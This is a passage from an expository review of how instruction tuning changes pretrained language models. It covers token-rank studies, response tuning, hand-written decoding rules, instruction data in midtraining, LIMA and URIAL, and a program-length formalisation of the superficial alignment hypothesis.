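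Zhang and colleagues read the shifted words as evidence that supervised tuning mostly teaches the surface style of the training data, while reinforcement learning adjusts the reasoning itself. Their examples are "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid" for supervised tuning, and "count", "sum", "configuration" and "operation" for reinforcement learning. These two word clouds are weak evidence for that claim, because "algorithm" is at least as mathematical as "configuration", and the reinforcement learning cloud comes from only 0.2% of positions.

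*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) has a cleaner starting point, Qwen3-14B-Base, which is a base model in the strict sense. Huan, Li and colleagues trained two versions of it on mathematics problems only. One had supervised tuning on correct solutions that a larger model wrote without long written-out reasoning, and the other had reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The tokens the supervised version chose were on average 10.6 places below the base model's top choice, compared with 0.98 places for the reinforcement learning version. A few extreme cases can dominate such an average. In a 500-token response, one token from rank 5,000 adds about ten places.

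Their KL divergences don't have that weakness, and they show the same pattern. On mathematics problems, the divergence from the base model was 0.372 after supervised tuning and 0.084 after reinforcement learning. On IFEval, whose requests are unrelated to the training problems, it was 0.283 after supervised tuning and 0.019 after reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning on mathematics thus moved the model about three-quarters as far on unrelated requests as on mathematics, whereas reinforcement learning barely moved it on unrelated requests. *SRFT* (2025) reports the same contrast for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with probability changes that cluster near zero after reinforcement learning and are much larger after supervised tuning.

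Meng and colleagues found the same pattern at 32 billion parameters using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average, so it gives the same result in either order and can't exceed 0.69. More than 83% of positions had a divergence near zero under DAPO, and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Supervised tuning changed many more positions and more often promoted tokens that had low probability under the base model. Its changes were concentrated where the base model's predictions had been uncertain, and the tuned model's predictions at those positions were much less uncertain.

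Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning differ in the source of the responses as well as the training method, so either could contribute to these differences. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it has just written, which consists mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability. The supervised versions in the studies by Huan, Zhang and Meng and their colleagues trained on text from other sources, largely other models. An unlikely token produces a larger update than a likely one, so text from other sources can change a model more. Supervised tuning on the model's own correct responses would separate the effect of the method from that of the source, but none of the three comparisons includes it.

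### Responses with written-out reasoning

In chat responses, the base model's first choices match the tuned model's more often after the opening, but this doesn't hold for every kind of response. Li and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with 1.5-billion-parameter base and instruct models from the same family. In both comparisons, the share of positions where the two models' first choices differed fell steeply to about 0.2, then rose back to about 0.3 and stayed there.

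The difference in size can't explain most of the disagreement, because the disagreement was low from the start when the small model was also a reasoning model. The differences that persisted were largely words such as "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively", which the reasoning model keeps using to start new sentences. Within a sentence, the disagreement dropped from about 0.4 at the first token to 0.15 a few tokens later. A model can question what it has written at the start of each new sentence, but nothing in the preceding text forces a base model to do so.

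Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. The persistence of "wait" doesn't establish that, because a habit can be both persistent and shallow. Their experiment in which the large model began sentences and a smaller model finished them is better evidence. On four sets of difficult problems, this kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance while using 30% to 50% less computation. However, the large model sometimes wrote more than the opening, because it continued each sentence until the two models had agreed on several tokens in a row.

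DeepSeek made this model by supervised tuning alone, on responses from the much larger R1, so the rebound is not an effect of reinforcement learning on this model. Meng and colleagues' supervised model also trained on responses from R1, and it differed from the base model throughout the response, though most near the start. Huan and colleagues saw words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively" spread to an ordinary request. After supervised tuning on mathematics solutions with written-out reasoning, their model's response to a request for a resignation email contained 158 tokens whose rank had shifted, including those three words. The version trained by reinforcement learning had 14 shifted tokens.

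## How much request-following a pretrained model already has

A base model would have chosen most of the tokens in a tuned model's response anyway, so instruction tuning may have little to add. Hewitt and colleagues tested this in 2024 by removing parts of instruction tuning that seem essential. They trained some models on responses alone and others on a single narrow task. In a last experiment, they skipped training and adjusted a base model's probabilities with three hand-written rules. With one exception, the models went from rarely answering ordinary requests to answering many of them, though often not well.

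### A contest with an instruction-tuned copy

Hewitt and colleagues compared each altered model with a copy of the same base model that had ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA, the curated set of 1,030 pairs. The base models were Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, an early model from Ai2. In each comparison, both models answered the requests in AlpacaEval 2, and a language model picked the better answer each time, with a correction for length because such judges tend to prefer long answers. A win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well. Untuned, Llama won 2.4% of its comparisons and OLMo won 4.7%. Hewitt and colleagues see no sharp line between following a request and not following it, but they found that typical base-model output scores in the low single digits and reasonable responses score above about 10%.

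All the models generated text by greedy decoding, which makes the test stricter. A model might give a recipe in a third of random samples and still get no credit if its greedy output is another request.

The LIMA-tuned opponent was weak, however. When Shi and colleagues tuned the same Llama model on LIMA, it won only 2.58% of comparisons with the benchmark's standard opponent, a version of GPT-4. So a model that wins 24% of the time against a LIMA-tuned copy, or even matches it, is still far from being a good assistant.

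### Training on responses alone

Response tuning keeps the chat template but leaves the user's turn empty. The loss is the same as in instruction tuning, with p(y | empty) in place of p(y | x). The model learns that a text beginning "Tiramisu is made by" is suitable for the assistant's turn, but the training data never include the request it answers. After training, the researchers put requests back into the user's turn and examined the model's responses.

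Response-tuned Llama won 43.3% of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned copy, and OLMo won 43.7%. These are averages over five training runs, with the number of passes through the data chosen on a separate set of 56 requests. Including the requests in training helped, since the instruction-tuned copies won more often, but most of the improvement over the base model came without them. In a blog post, Hewitt and colleagues say the lead author ran the experiment to check an extreme case and expected the model to write nonsense.

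Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways that information about requests could have entered the training. The template's markers contain the words "user" and "assistant", which appear in conversation transcripts in a base model's training data. When the meaningless labels "A" and "B" replaced these words, response-tuned Llama still had a win rate of 41.8%. Some responses begin by restating the request, which would teach the model to connect a question with its answer. GPT-4 identified 99 such responses in LIMA and rewrote them without the restatement. OLMo trained on the rewritten data had a win rate of 43.3%, almost the same as before, although it varied more between runs.

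Another group independently tried response tuning in the same year and got the same result. After training on responses alone, its models could also recognise and refuse unsafe requests. This is harder, because the model has to tell from the request whether to refuse. The group saw similar behaviour when it put the responses in an untuned model's prompt instead of training on them.

### Telling the right response from the wrong one

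Response tuning can only work this way if the base model already connects requests with suitable responses. The model might give every good response a low probability, yet give the one that fits the request a higher probability than the others. Training that raises the probability of all response-like text would then be enough for the model to follow requests.

As an invented example for the tiramisu request, suppose response tuning multiplies the weight of every response-like text by 1,000, whatever its subject, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one.

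| Continuation | Base model | After the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Another request | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Other web text | 0.2899 | 0.03 |
| A tiramisu recipe | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| An explanation of kickball | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The recipe is 100 times as likely as the explanation of kickball both before and after the boost. But the recipe's probability has risen from 1% to 90%, even though the boost didn't depend on the request.

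Hewitt and colleagues tested whether base models have this ordering. They drew two unrelated request-response pairs, (x, y) and (x′, y′), from the Alpaca data and checked whether the model gives the right response a higher probability than the other one:

p(y | x) > p(y′ | x)

Guessing would be right for half the pairs. The Llama base model was right for 80.4% of them and its instruction-tuned version for 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Instruction tuning didn't improve the ordering in either model, so something else must explain the base models' low win rates. The likely cause is that other kinds of text, such as further requests, have a higher probability than either response.

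The comparison is easy, though, because a response about mascarpone only has to share a subject with the tiramisu request to get a higher probability than one about kickball. Base models evidently match requests with responses on the right subject, but the result doesn't show whether they favor a correct recipe over a faulty one. Length also affects the result, because a long text has a lower total probability than a short one, other things being equal. In some of the failures, the model may have given a short, irrelevant response a higher probability than a long, correct one.

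*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tests whether models keep track of objects in a story, using an explicit task with open-ended questions and an implicit task that doesn't depend on answering them. The tuned versions of Ai2's OLMo 2 models scored up to 52.4 percentage points higher than their base models on the explicit task. They did no better on the implicit task, where the smallest model, with one billion parameters, scored 78.0% after tuning, down from 88.5%. Testing the base models only by asking questions would therefore have badly underestimated them. The released OLMo 2 chat models also had preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, so if those are the tuned versions here, the gains may not all come from instruction tuning.

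### Training on one narrow task

Response tuning on LIMA still shows the model about a thousand varied, well-written answers, which may teach it what a good response looks like in general. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues restored the requests but trained on only one task at a time, with responses that had the wrong form for almost any other request.

The table shows the win rates against the copies tuned on LIMA.

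| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Descriptions of short programs, answered in Python | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics problems, with worked solutions | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Titles of poems, answered with the poem | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Names of dishes, answered with a recipe | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
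| Ratings of two chess players, answered with a game | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems mostly didn't respond to other requests with poems or gibberish. The models trained on tasks other than chess wrote something like an ordinary answer when asked how US states got their names, though not always a true one. For example, one model wrote that Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent.

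The trained style appeared mainly on requests that resembled the training data. Hewitt and colleagues measured this for the model trained on school mathematics, by comparing each new request with the training requests and each response with the training responses. Requests very close to a mathematics problem got the dataset's layout and notation. Most other requests got ordinary prose with an odd leftover at the end, four hash signs and a whole number, which is how the dataset marks a final answer. So training a model on one task can fail to make it do that task everywhere, and still turn it into a general chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers who tune a model for a narrow purpose to give it the safety tests they would give a chatbot. (Narrow tuning on some kinds of data can also change a model's character, which is a different effect.)

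The model trained on chess was the exception. It answered almost every request with a chess game, and its win rates were close to those of the base models. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games start in so few ways, often with "1. e4". A predictable first token isn't enough to explain the result, since every recipe in the recipe data began with a hyphen. But almost any list can follow a hyphen, including a list of states, whereas little except a chess game can follow "1. e4". Once the model has written those tokens, the base model's predictions keep it on chess. The chess data also contains no requests in ordinary language, so the model gets no practice in using them.

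*Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024) used training data that contained no requests or answers. It cut random web texts in half, put the first half in the place of the request, and had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write the rest. Models tuned on these continuations also followed instructions. At first sight this is more surprising than the poetry result, because a base model already continues text. However, chat models wrote the continuations, and their prose may carry an assistant's habits even when the text contains no request. Repeating the experiment with the original second halves would show whether those habits explain the result.

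### Three rules instead of training

So many kinds of tuning produce request-following that the necessary change may be a simple one. Hewitt and colleagues tried to write such a change by hand. They combined the probabilities of the Llama base model with those of a small program of about twenty lines:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) is the total over all tokens, which makes the results add up to one. A token needs a reasonable probability from both parts to do well. The program gives each token a score and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, so a score of s multiplies the token's weight by e^s. Three rules set the scores:

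- The end token's score rises steadily with the length of the response, to 15 at 250 tokens. Its weight is multiplied by about 20 after 50 tokens, 1,800 after 125 and 3.3 million after 250.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score at every step. The angle bracket and vertical bar that appear in the template's markers get −4, which divides their weight by about 55. "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6. Tokens for bullet points, headings and new lines, along with the exclamation mark, get +1.
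- Every token that has already appeared gets −1.5, which cuts its weight to 22%. The rule makes no exception for common words such as "the".

For example, suppose the base model's reply to the tiramisu request starts with an angle bracket with probability 0.50, "I" with 0.30 and "Tiramisu" with 0.10, and other tokens share the remaining 0.10. The rules' fixed scores don't change the weight of "Tiramisu", but they cut the bracket's to 0.009 and that of "I" to 0.002. After rescaling, "Tiramisu" has a probability of about 0.47 and is the most likely first token. The base model then continues much as it would if someone had typed that word for it.

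Each rule counters a tendency of the base model. According to Hewitt and colleagues, the base model's responses run too long because the end token doesn't become the most likely next token early enough. The model also repeats the template's formatting, or writes something like "I don't know". It often writes a reasonable first sentence followed by variations of it, so the third rule discourages repetition.

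| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4% |
| All three rules | 24.4% |
| Without the rule for the end token | 10.4% |
| Without the penalty for repetition | 14.3% |
| Without the fixed scores | 16.3% |

The three rules together do about as well as the best single-task training for this model. Removing the rules one at a time lowers the score by 14.0, 10.1 and 8.1 points. These losses add up to more than the 22 points that all three gain together, so the rules depend on each other. For example, stopping at the right time helps more when the text before the stop isn't a string of formatting symbols.

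The rules use almost no information about the request. The paper describes the repetition penalty as covering only the response, but the published code also counts the words in the request, which discourages the model from copying them. This may matter a little, since base models often fail by repeating the question. But nothing in the program connects a question about kickball with an explanation of kickball, so that connection has to come from the base model.

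The outputs are still poor. Hewitt and colleagues print three sample answers, not selected for quality, and consider only the one about kickball really good. A request for actors who started their careers on Broadway got a list of shows and films, and the question about state names got a general description of the United States. They also chose the rules and scores by hand, after seeing how this base model failed with this template. Even a short program can take a long search to find, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how easy it is to find the right change.

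The program also doesn't show what training does. Hewitt and colleagues think models probably don't learn these rules when they train on a single task. They describe the program as a constructive proof that some simple change is enough, which is fair if "enough" means a 24% win rate against a weak opponent.

### Request-like text in the pretraining data

All of these results would be less surprising if the base models had already trained on requests and responses during pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues raise this objection and used two models because of it. They could not rule out instruction data in Llama-2's pretraining, but OLMo's developers had not intentionally included any. The response-tuned versions of the two models reached almost the same win rate, and training on a single task helped both, so deliberately included instruction data is unlikely to explain the results.

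Ordinary web text contains many questions with answers, in forums, exercises and help pages, and a crawl from after late 2022 can also contain conversations with ChatGPT. The forums and help pages are only a weak objection to the claim that a pretrained model can already follow requests, because the model has to learn the connection between requests and responses from something. Chatbot transcripts would be a stronger objection, but they can't be necessary, because GPT-3 already followed requests better in 2020 when a few examples came before them.

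The objection is stronger for newer models, many of which, like Olmo 3, go through midtraining before they are tuned. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining data often includes text in instruction format, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that the practice is spreading among mainstream models. *OLMo-Detect* documents that the midtraining pool for OLMo 2 contains 17 billion tokens from the FLAN collection of rewritten academic tasks. An experimenter who repeated the work of Hewitt and colleagues on OLMo 2 would therefore lose the control that the older OLMo provided.

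Olmo 3's midtraining data includes even more requests and responses. According to Ettinger and colleagues, FLAN makes up 5% of the 100-billion-token mix, and Tülu 3, a set of requests and responses that Ai2 built for instruction tuning, makes up 1.1%. Three other sources of questions and answers make up 13.9%. About a fifth of the mix is therefore questions or requests with their answers, not counting the written-out reasoning. The Tülu 3 portion alone has 1.45 million documents, about 1,400 times the number of examples in LIMA.

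Developers include this data because it helps. Using an intermediate version of the mix, Ettinger and colleagues compared base models trained with and without the instruction data and written-out reasoning, keeping the number of tokens the same. The average benchmark score was 50.7 with them and 48.8 without, and every group of tasks improved. Because they removed both kinds of data together, the result doesn't show how much the instruction data contributed. *OctoThinker* (2025) better isolates the effect of instruction data, in experiments where it made up just 1% of the midtraining mix. The benefit appeared during reinforcement learning, after 150 to 200 steps.

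The format of this data affects the base model's behaviour too. When Ettinger and colleagues midtrained on the Tülu 3 data with a chat template's special tokens, the base model began to write those tokens in its answers. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. A template in ordinary text lowered the score only to 46.02. For the final mix, the team removed the template and separated the messages with blank lines.

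Base models now differ widely in how often they answer a question given to them without a template or examples. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions in this form and had a language model judge whether each output answered the question, correctly or not, or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so the researchers called it a nearly pure base model. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when a suitable template framed the question as part of a conversation.

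Adding text around the question lowered the scores of Qwen2.5's mathematics models. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.2 on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question and 23.8 when four worked examples came first. With the template from DeepSeek's R1 work, its average was 0.0. Qwen's developers had used question-and-answer data from chat models in pretraining, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the model saw each question joined directly to its answer. They haven't confirmed this, but it would explain why the question alone works best. If they are right, pretraining had already given these "base" models something close to instruction tuning.

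Instruction data in pretraining doesn't always have such a strong effect. The OLMo 2 base models had FLAN in their midtraining data, and at least one of them still scored 52.4 points below its tuned version on open-ended questions about stories. When OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, the academic tasks were also a poor substitute for customers' requests. Models that saw instruction data early can still benefit from later tuning. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which models with instruction data in pretraining did better than models without it, even after both were instruction-tuned. That work left open whether the advantage survives long reasoning-focused tuning and reinforcement learning.

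In *FineInstructions* (2026), researchers almost completely removed the distinction between pretraining and instruction tuning. They converted web documents into requests with answers, about three per document, and pretrained models of 1.8 billion parameters on them. The larger of the two datasets has about 300 billion tokens. These models don't train on ordinary web text first, so researchers can't measure how much request-following they had before they saw requests. To repeat the experiments of Hewitt and colleagues today, researchers would need a model like their OLMo, with open pretraining data and no deliberate instruction data. A stronger test would pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with request-like text and one without it, and then give both the same response tuning.

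## How much information instruction tuning adds

Hewitt and colleagues used about twenty lines of code to get a base model to answer many requests, so instruction tuning may not need to add much. The general form of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model's knowledge and abilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, meaning turning a base model into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a small set of examples should be enough.

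### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 request-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange forums, 200 from wikiHow articles, 150 from stories and poems on a Reddit writing forum, and 50 from a collection of academic tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted the requests to vary but the responses to sound like the same helpful assistant. They tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Llama on these pairs, without preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

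Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new requests with those of other assistants from April 2023. They rated LIMA's response equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against an older OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a Llama model of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

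When Zhou and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness stayed flat. More varied requests and better responses did raise the ratings. Adding a few examples of something missing from the data also helped. The 1,000 pairs contained no conversations with several turns, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 example conversations, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty conversations can hardly teach a model to converse from nothing, so the ability must have come largely from pretraining.

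The number of examples understates the amount of training, though, since the final model had gone through them between five and ten times. Zhou and colleagues picked the stopping point by hand because the loss on held-out answers rose even as the responses improved.

### Few weights, or none

Methods that change only a small part of a model also support the hypothesis. LoRA (2022), a popular one, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million entries. Instead of training all of them, a rank-8 LoRA update trains two thin matrices with a total of 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. *BitDelta* (2024) compresses the difference between a fully tuned model and its base model to about one bit per weight, with little loss of performance.

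Their findings on token ranks led Lin and colleagues to try aligning base models with a prompt alone, without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, uses a 1,011-token prompt that consists of general instructions followed by three example requests and responses. The researchers rewrote the responses in the style of ChatGPT. Each restates the question warmly, gives a numbered list where that fits, and closes with a summary. One request is for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the response comforts the user and explains the ethical problem.

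Lin and colleagues had OpenAI's models rate the answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on six qualities. These are the averages:

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The tuned Mistral model had supervised tuning only, while the two tuned Llama models also had reinforcement learning. On the two stronger base models, URIAL did better than tuning, both with and without reinforcement learning. The style of its examples accounts for much of URIAL's advantage. With three ordinary examples in a plain style, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18.

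URIAL's prompt also includes instructions to be engaging and safe, which are two of the six qualities rated. A rise in the safety rating from 1.57 to 4.29 accounts for nearly a third of URIAL's gain on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues adapted the prompt's general instructions from those of Llama-2-chat, so the prompt contains some of the Llama-2-chat developers' decisions about how an assistant should behave. Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a replacement for tuning in coding, mathematics or work as an agent.

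### The same examples in a prompt and in training

URIAL did less well on an established test and with newer models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* using MT-Bench, in which a model answers a request and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10. With URIAL, the Llama-3-70B base model averaged 6.40, against 8.74 for Meta's tuned version. GPT-4's base model, which OpenAI let the researchers use, averaged 6.50 with URIAL, against 8.99 for GPT-4 itself.

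Most of the gap came from the follow-ups. Llama-3-70B with URIAL scored 7.71 on first requests and 5.09 on follow-ups, while the tuned version scored 8.96 and 8.51. URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups, and adding one to each raised the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.31 to 6.44. The tuned models also had other training, so instruction tuning alone doesn't account for the full gaps.

Zhao and colleagues found that part of URIAL's success came from its text generation settings rather than from its prompt. Lin and colleagues had used greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated tokens. With those settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first requests, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. This agrees with Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, in which a rule against repetition was one of three rules that made a base model answer. The settings hardly affected the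 tuned model, which gave good responses even with much more random sampling.

Most of the remaining improvement came from the three responses in the prompt. Mistral scored 6.94 with the responses alone and 6.99 with the complete pairs. Response tuning had given a similar result in training. With the requests alone, Mistral scored 5.90, lower than with no examples. Pairing each request with a response to a different kind of request lowered the score to 4.13.

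Zhao and colleagues compared prompting and tuning using the same high-quality examples. On first requests, the two methods did equally well for Mistral up to about 50 examples. Beyond that, tuning kept improving, whereas prompting had levelled off after 10 to 30. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better from 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompt. On follow-ups, however, tuning was better throughout, and adding examples to the prompt lowered the score below that of the base model with no prompt. The prompted model seems to have copied the single-turn format of the examples too closely. A prompt can therefore make a base model behave like a tuned one on requests similar to the examples, but this behaviour may not carry over as well to other situations.

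### Better style without better answers

Much of the evidence so far comes from people or models judging which response is better. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how misleading such judgments can be in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They tuned GPT-2 and Llama models on ChatGPT's responses, taken mainly from conversations users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

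On tests with definite answers, the tuned models were no better than their base models. Llama-13B correctly answered 20% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions benchmark before tuning and 15% after it, while ChatGPT answered 31%. But tuning brought Llama-13B's style very close to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT used a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the tuned model 81%. The share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the tuned model gives an entirely wrong explanation of a reinforcement learning technique, organized into an overview, a list of differences and a conclusion.

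Gudibande and colleagues still agree that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining. Their results weaken one argument for the superficial alignment hypothesis: that a lightly tuned model must be nearly as capable as GPT-4 because people often like its responses as much. But their results are also what the hypothesis predicts, since tuning that teaches only style should leave a weaker model's knowledge roughly unchanged. However, when they tuned Llama-13B on 6,000 questions and answers modelled on the benchmark, its score rose to 27%.

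Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, made the more direct objection. They tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on growing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Accuracy kept rising, and they fitted it with a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is accuracy, D the number of examples and b a constant for each model and task. If b were 4, for example, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by 1.19. The formula gives zero accuracy with no tuning data and has no upper limit, so it can only describe the range that they tested. Still, a steady rise is different from the plateau in LIMA. The likeliest reason is the measure, as LIMA's plateau was in ChatGPT's ratings of helpfulness.

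Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 pairs, and separately on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two versions' responses using LIMA's evaluation instructions, it rated the LIMA version's response better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's better 0.24% of the time.

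Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the mistakes. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. But they acknowledge that a model may be learning to apply reasoning it already had, and accuracy alone can't distinguish that from learning to reason. They also state the hypothesis more strictly than Zhou and colleagues did, with knowledge coming "entirely" rather than "almost entirely" from pretraining.

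### Task complexity

These disputes are hard to settle because the hypothesis leaves terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) restated it in terms of the length of a computer program, which researchers can at least estimate.

In their framework, a task T consists of possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are problems, and an output scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that reaches it:

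C(T_δ) = the smallest len(P) such that score(P) ≥ δ

This program has to contain everything it needs, including any knowledge of English. A second quantity gives the program free use of a model's weights, written θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest len(P) such that score(P, using θ) ≥ δ

The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

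The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cut-off for what counts as "simple", so they plot the best score reached at each program length.

Researchers can only find upper bounds on these lengths. If a program of 5,000 bits reaches the target, the complexity is at most 5,000 bits. Proving that it is exactly 5,000 would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general procedure can do this because none can always tell whether a program will finish. The bounds are especially loose for C(T_δ), the complexity without the model. One program that reaches the target contains the model's weights and is gigabytes long, but there may be a far shorter one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore never calculate I(T_δ ; θ). The claim that school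 mathematics is complex without a model remains an assumption, though a reasonable one.

The framework compares the three kinds of support for the hypothesis by program length. A program can contain tuning examples and train the model on them, or contain a LoRA update, or contain a prompt. Its length is the size of the Python script plus any data or weights it stores, not counting standard software libraries. The model itself compresses the examples and prompts, using about −log₂ p bits for a token to which it gives probability p. A token with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and one with probability 0.01 takes 6.6. This is the training loss in different units, so the invented response with a loss of 4.83 in the earlier calculation would take 7 bits to store. Text that the base model already predicts well therefore adds little to the program's length.

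### Programs of a few hundred bytes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. For most experiments they used checkpoints from before midtraining, so the requests and responses that Ai2 added at that stage can't explain the results. With an empty prompt, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems.

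| Task and model | Score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Olmo 3 32B | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| School mathematics, Olmo 3 32B | 78.4% | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| English to French, Olmo 3 7B | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |

BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human translation. The 151-kilobyte program is about the size of one photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection. It is 275 times as long as the 545-byte program but scores only 6.2 percentage points higher, and even the largest programs hardly improved on its score.

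The shortest programs mostly used prompts, and the script for a program of that kind takes 3,704 bits (463 bytes) without the prompt. If the 545-byte program is one of these, its compressed prompt is only 82 bytes. A prompt that small can't teach arithmetic, so the starting score must be low in large part because the base model fails to produce answers in a usable form.

Longer programs did better when they used tuning examples, and the longest did better when they used LoRA updates. Instruction following needed more information than its common description as a matter of format might suggest. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit constraints, all three models needed more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best score.

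Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared checkpoints. Starting from random weights, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% in mathematics or 26.6% on IFEval, where even nonsense can satisfy a rule such as avoiding commas. From the pretrained checkpoint, the best scores were 67.6% in mathematics, with a program of 5 million bits, and 68.5% on IFEval, with one of 25 million bits. After post-training, which covers all the tuning stages, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain. SmolLM3's best scores also rose with post-training, from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. The researchers interpret these results to mean that pretraining makes good performance possible, but only with a long program, and that post-training makes it possible with a very short one.

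This can't all be attributed to instruction tuning, because the Olmo model had also been through the later tuning stages, and both models had gone through midtraining in between. As Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out, post-training for both models also included training data for these two benchmarks, so the weights already contained some of the information that a program would otherwise have to supply.

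Their figure of 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, for SmolLM3's best mathematics score before post-training is probably far too high. That is about the size of all 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program apparently stores a whole tuned copy of the model. Yet the compressed training set takes only about 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training exactly should produce the same weights and be more than a thousand times shorter. The same reasoning applies to *BitDelta*, since one bit for each of 3 billion weights is still about 100 times the size of the data.

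The framework does answer part of Raghavendra and colleagues' objection. Because the definition includes the target score, a task can be simple at 72% and complex at 95%, so steady gains from more data no longer contradict the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counted as superficial only what a model can gain by retraining its output layer, and found that reasoning needs more. The framework offers an answer here too, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues showed that retraining this layer gives neither short programs nor high scores. But the hypothesis is also hard to refute, because it fixes neither a target score nor a limit on program length.

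### What a short program leaves open

The program length that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure doesn't include the data and computation used to find the program, and some of their LoRA updates came from training on 395,000 mathematics examples. This matters when judging whether tuning only brings out behaviour that could already be elicited easily.

A response can take little information to specify and still be very hard to find. Suppose a base model gives an excellent response a probability of 10⁻³⁰. A program that uses the model's own probabilities as the code can specify that response in 100 bits, or less than 13 bytes, but someone sampling from the model would need about 10³⁰ attempts to get it. A program for a whole task has to work on many requests, so its length doesn't correspond to a probability so directly. It can still be short and practically impossible to find without the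 training data.

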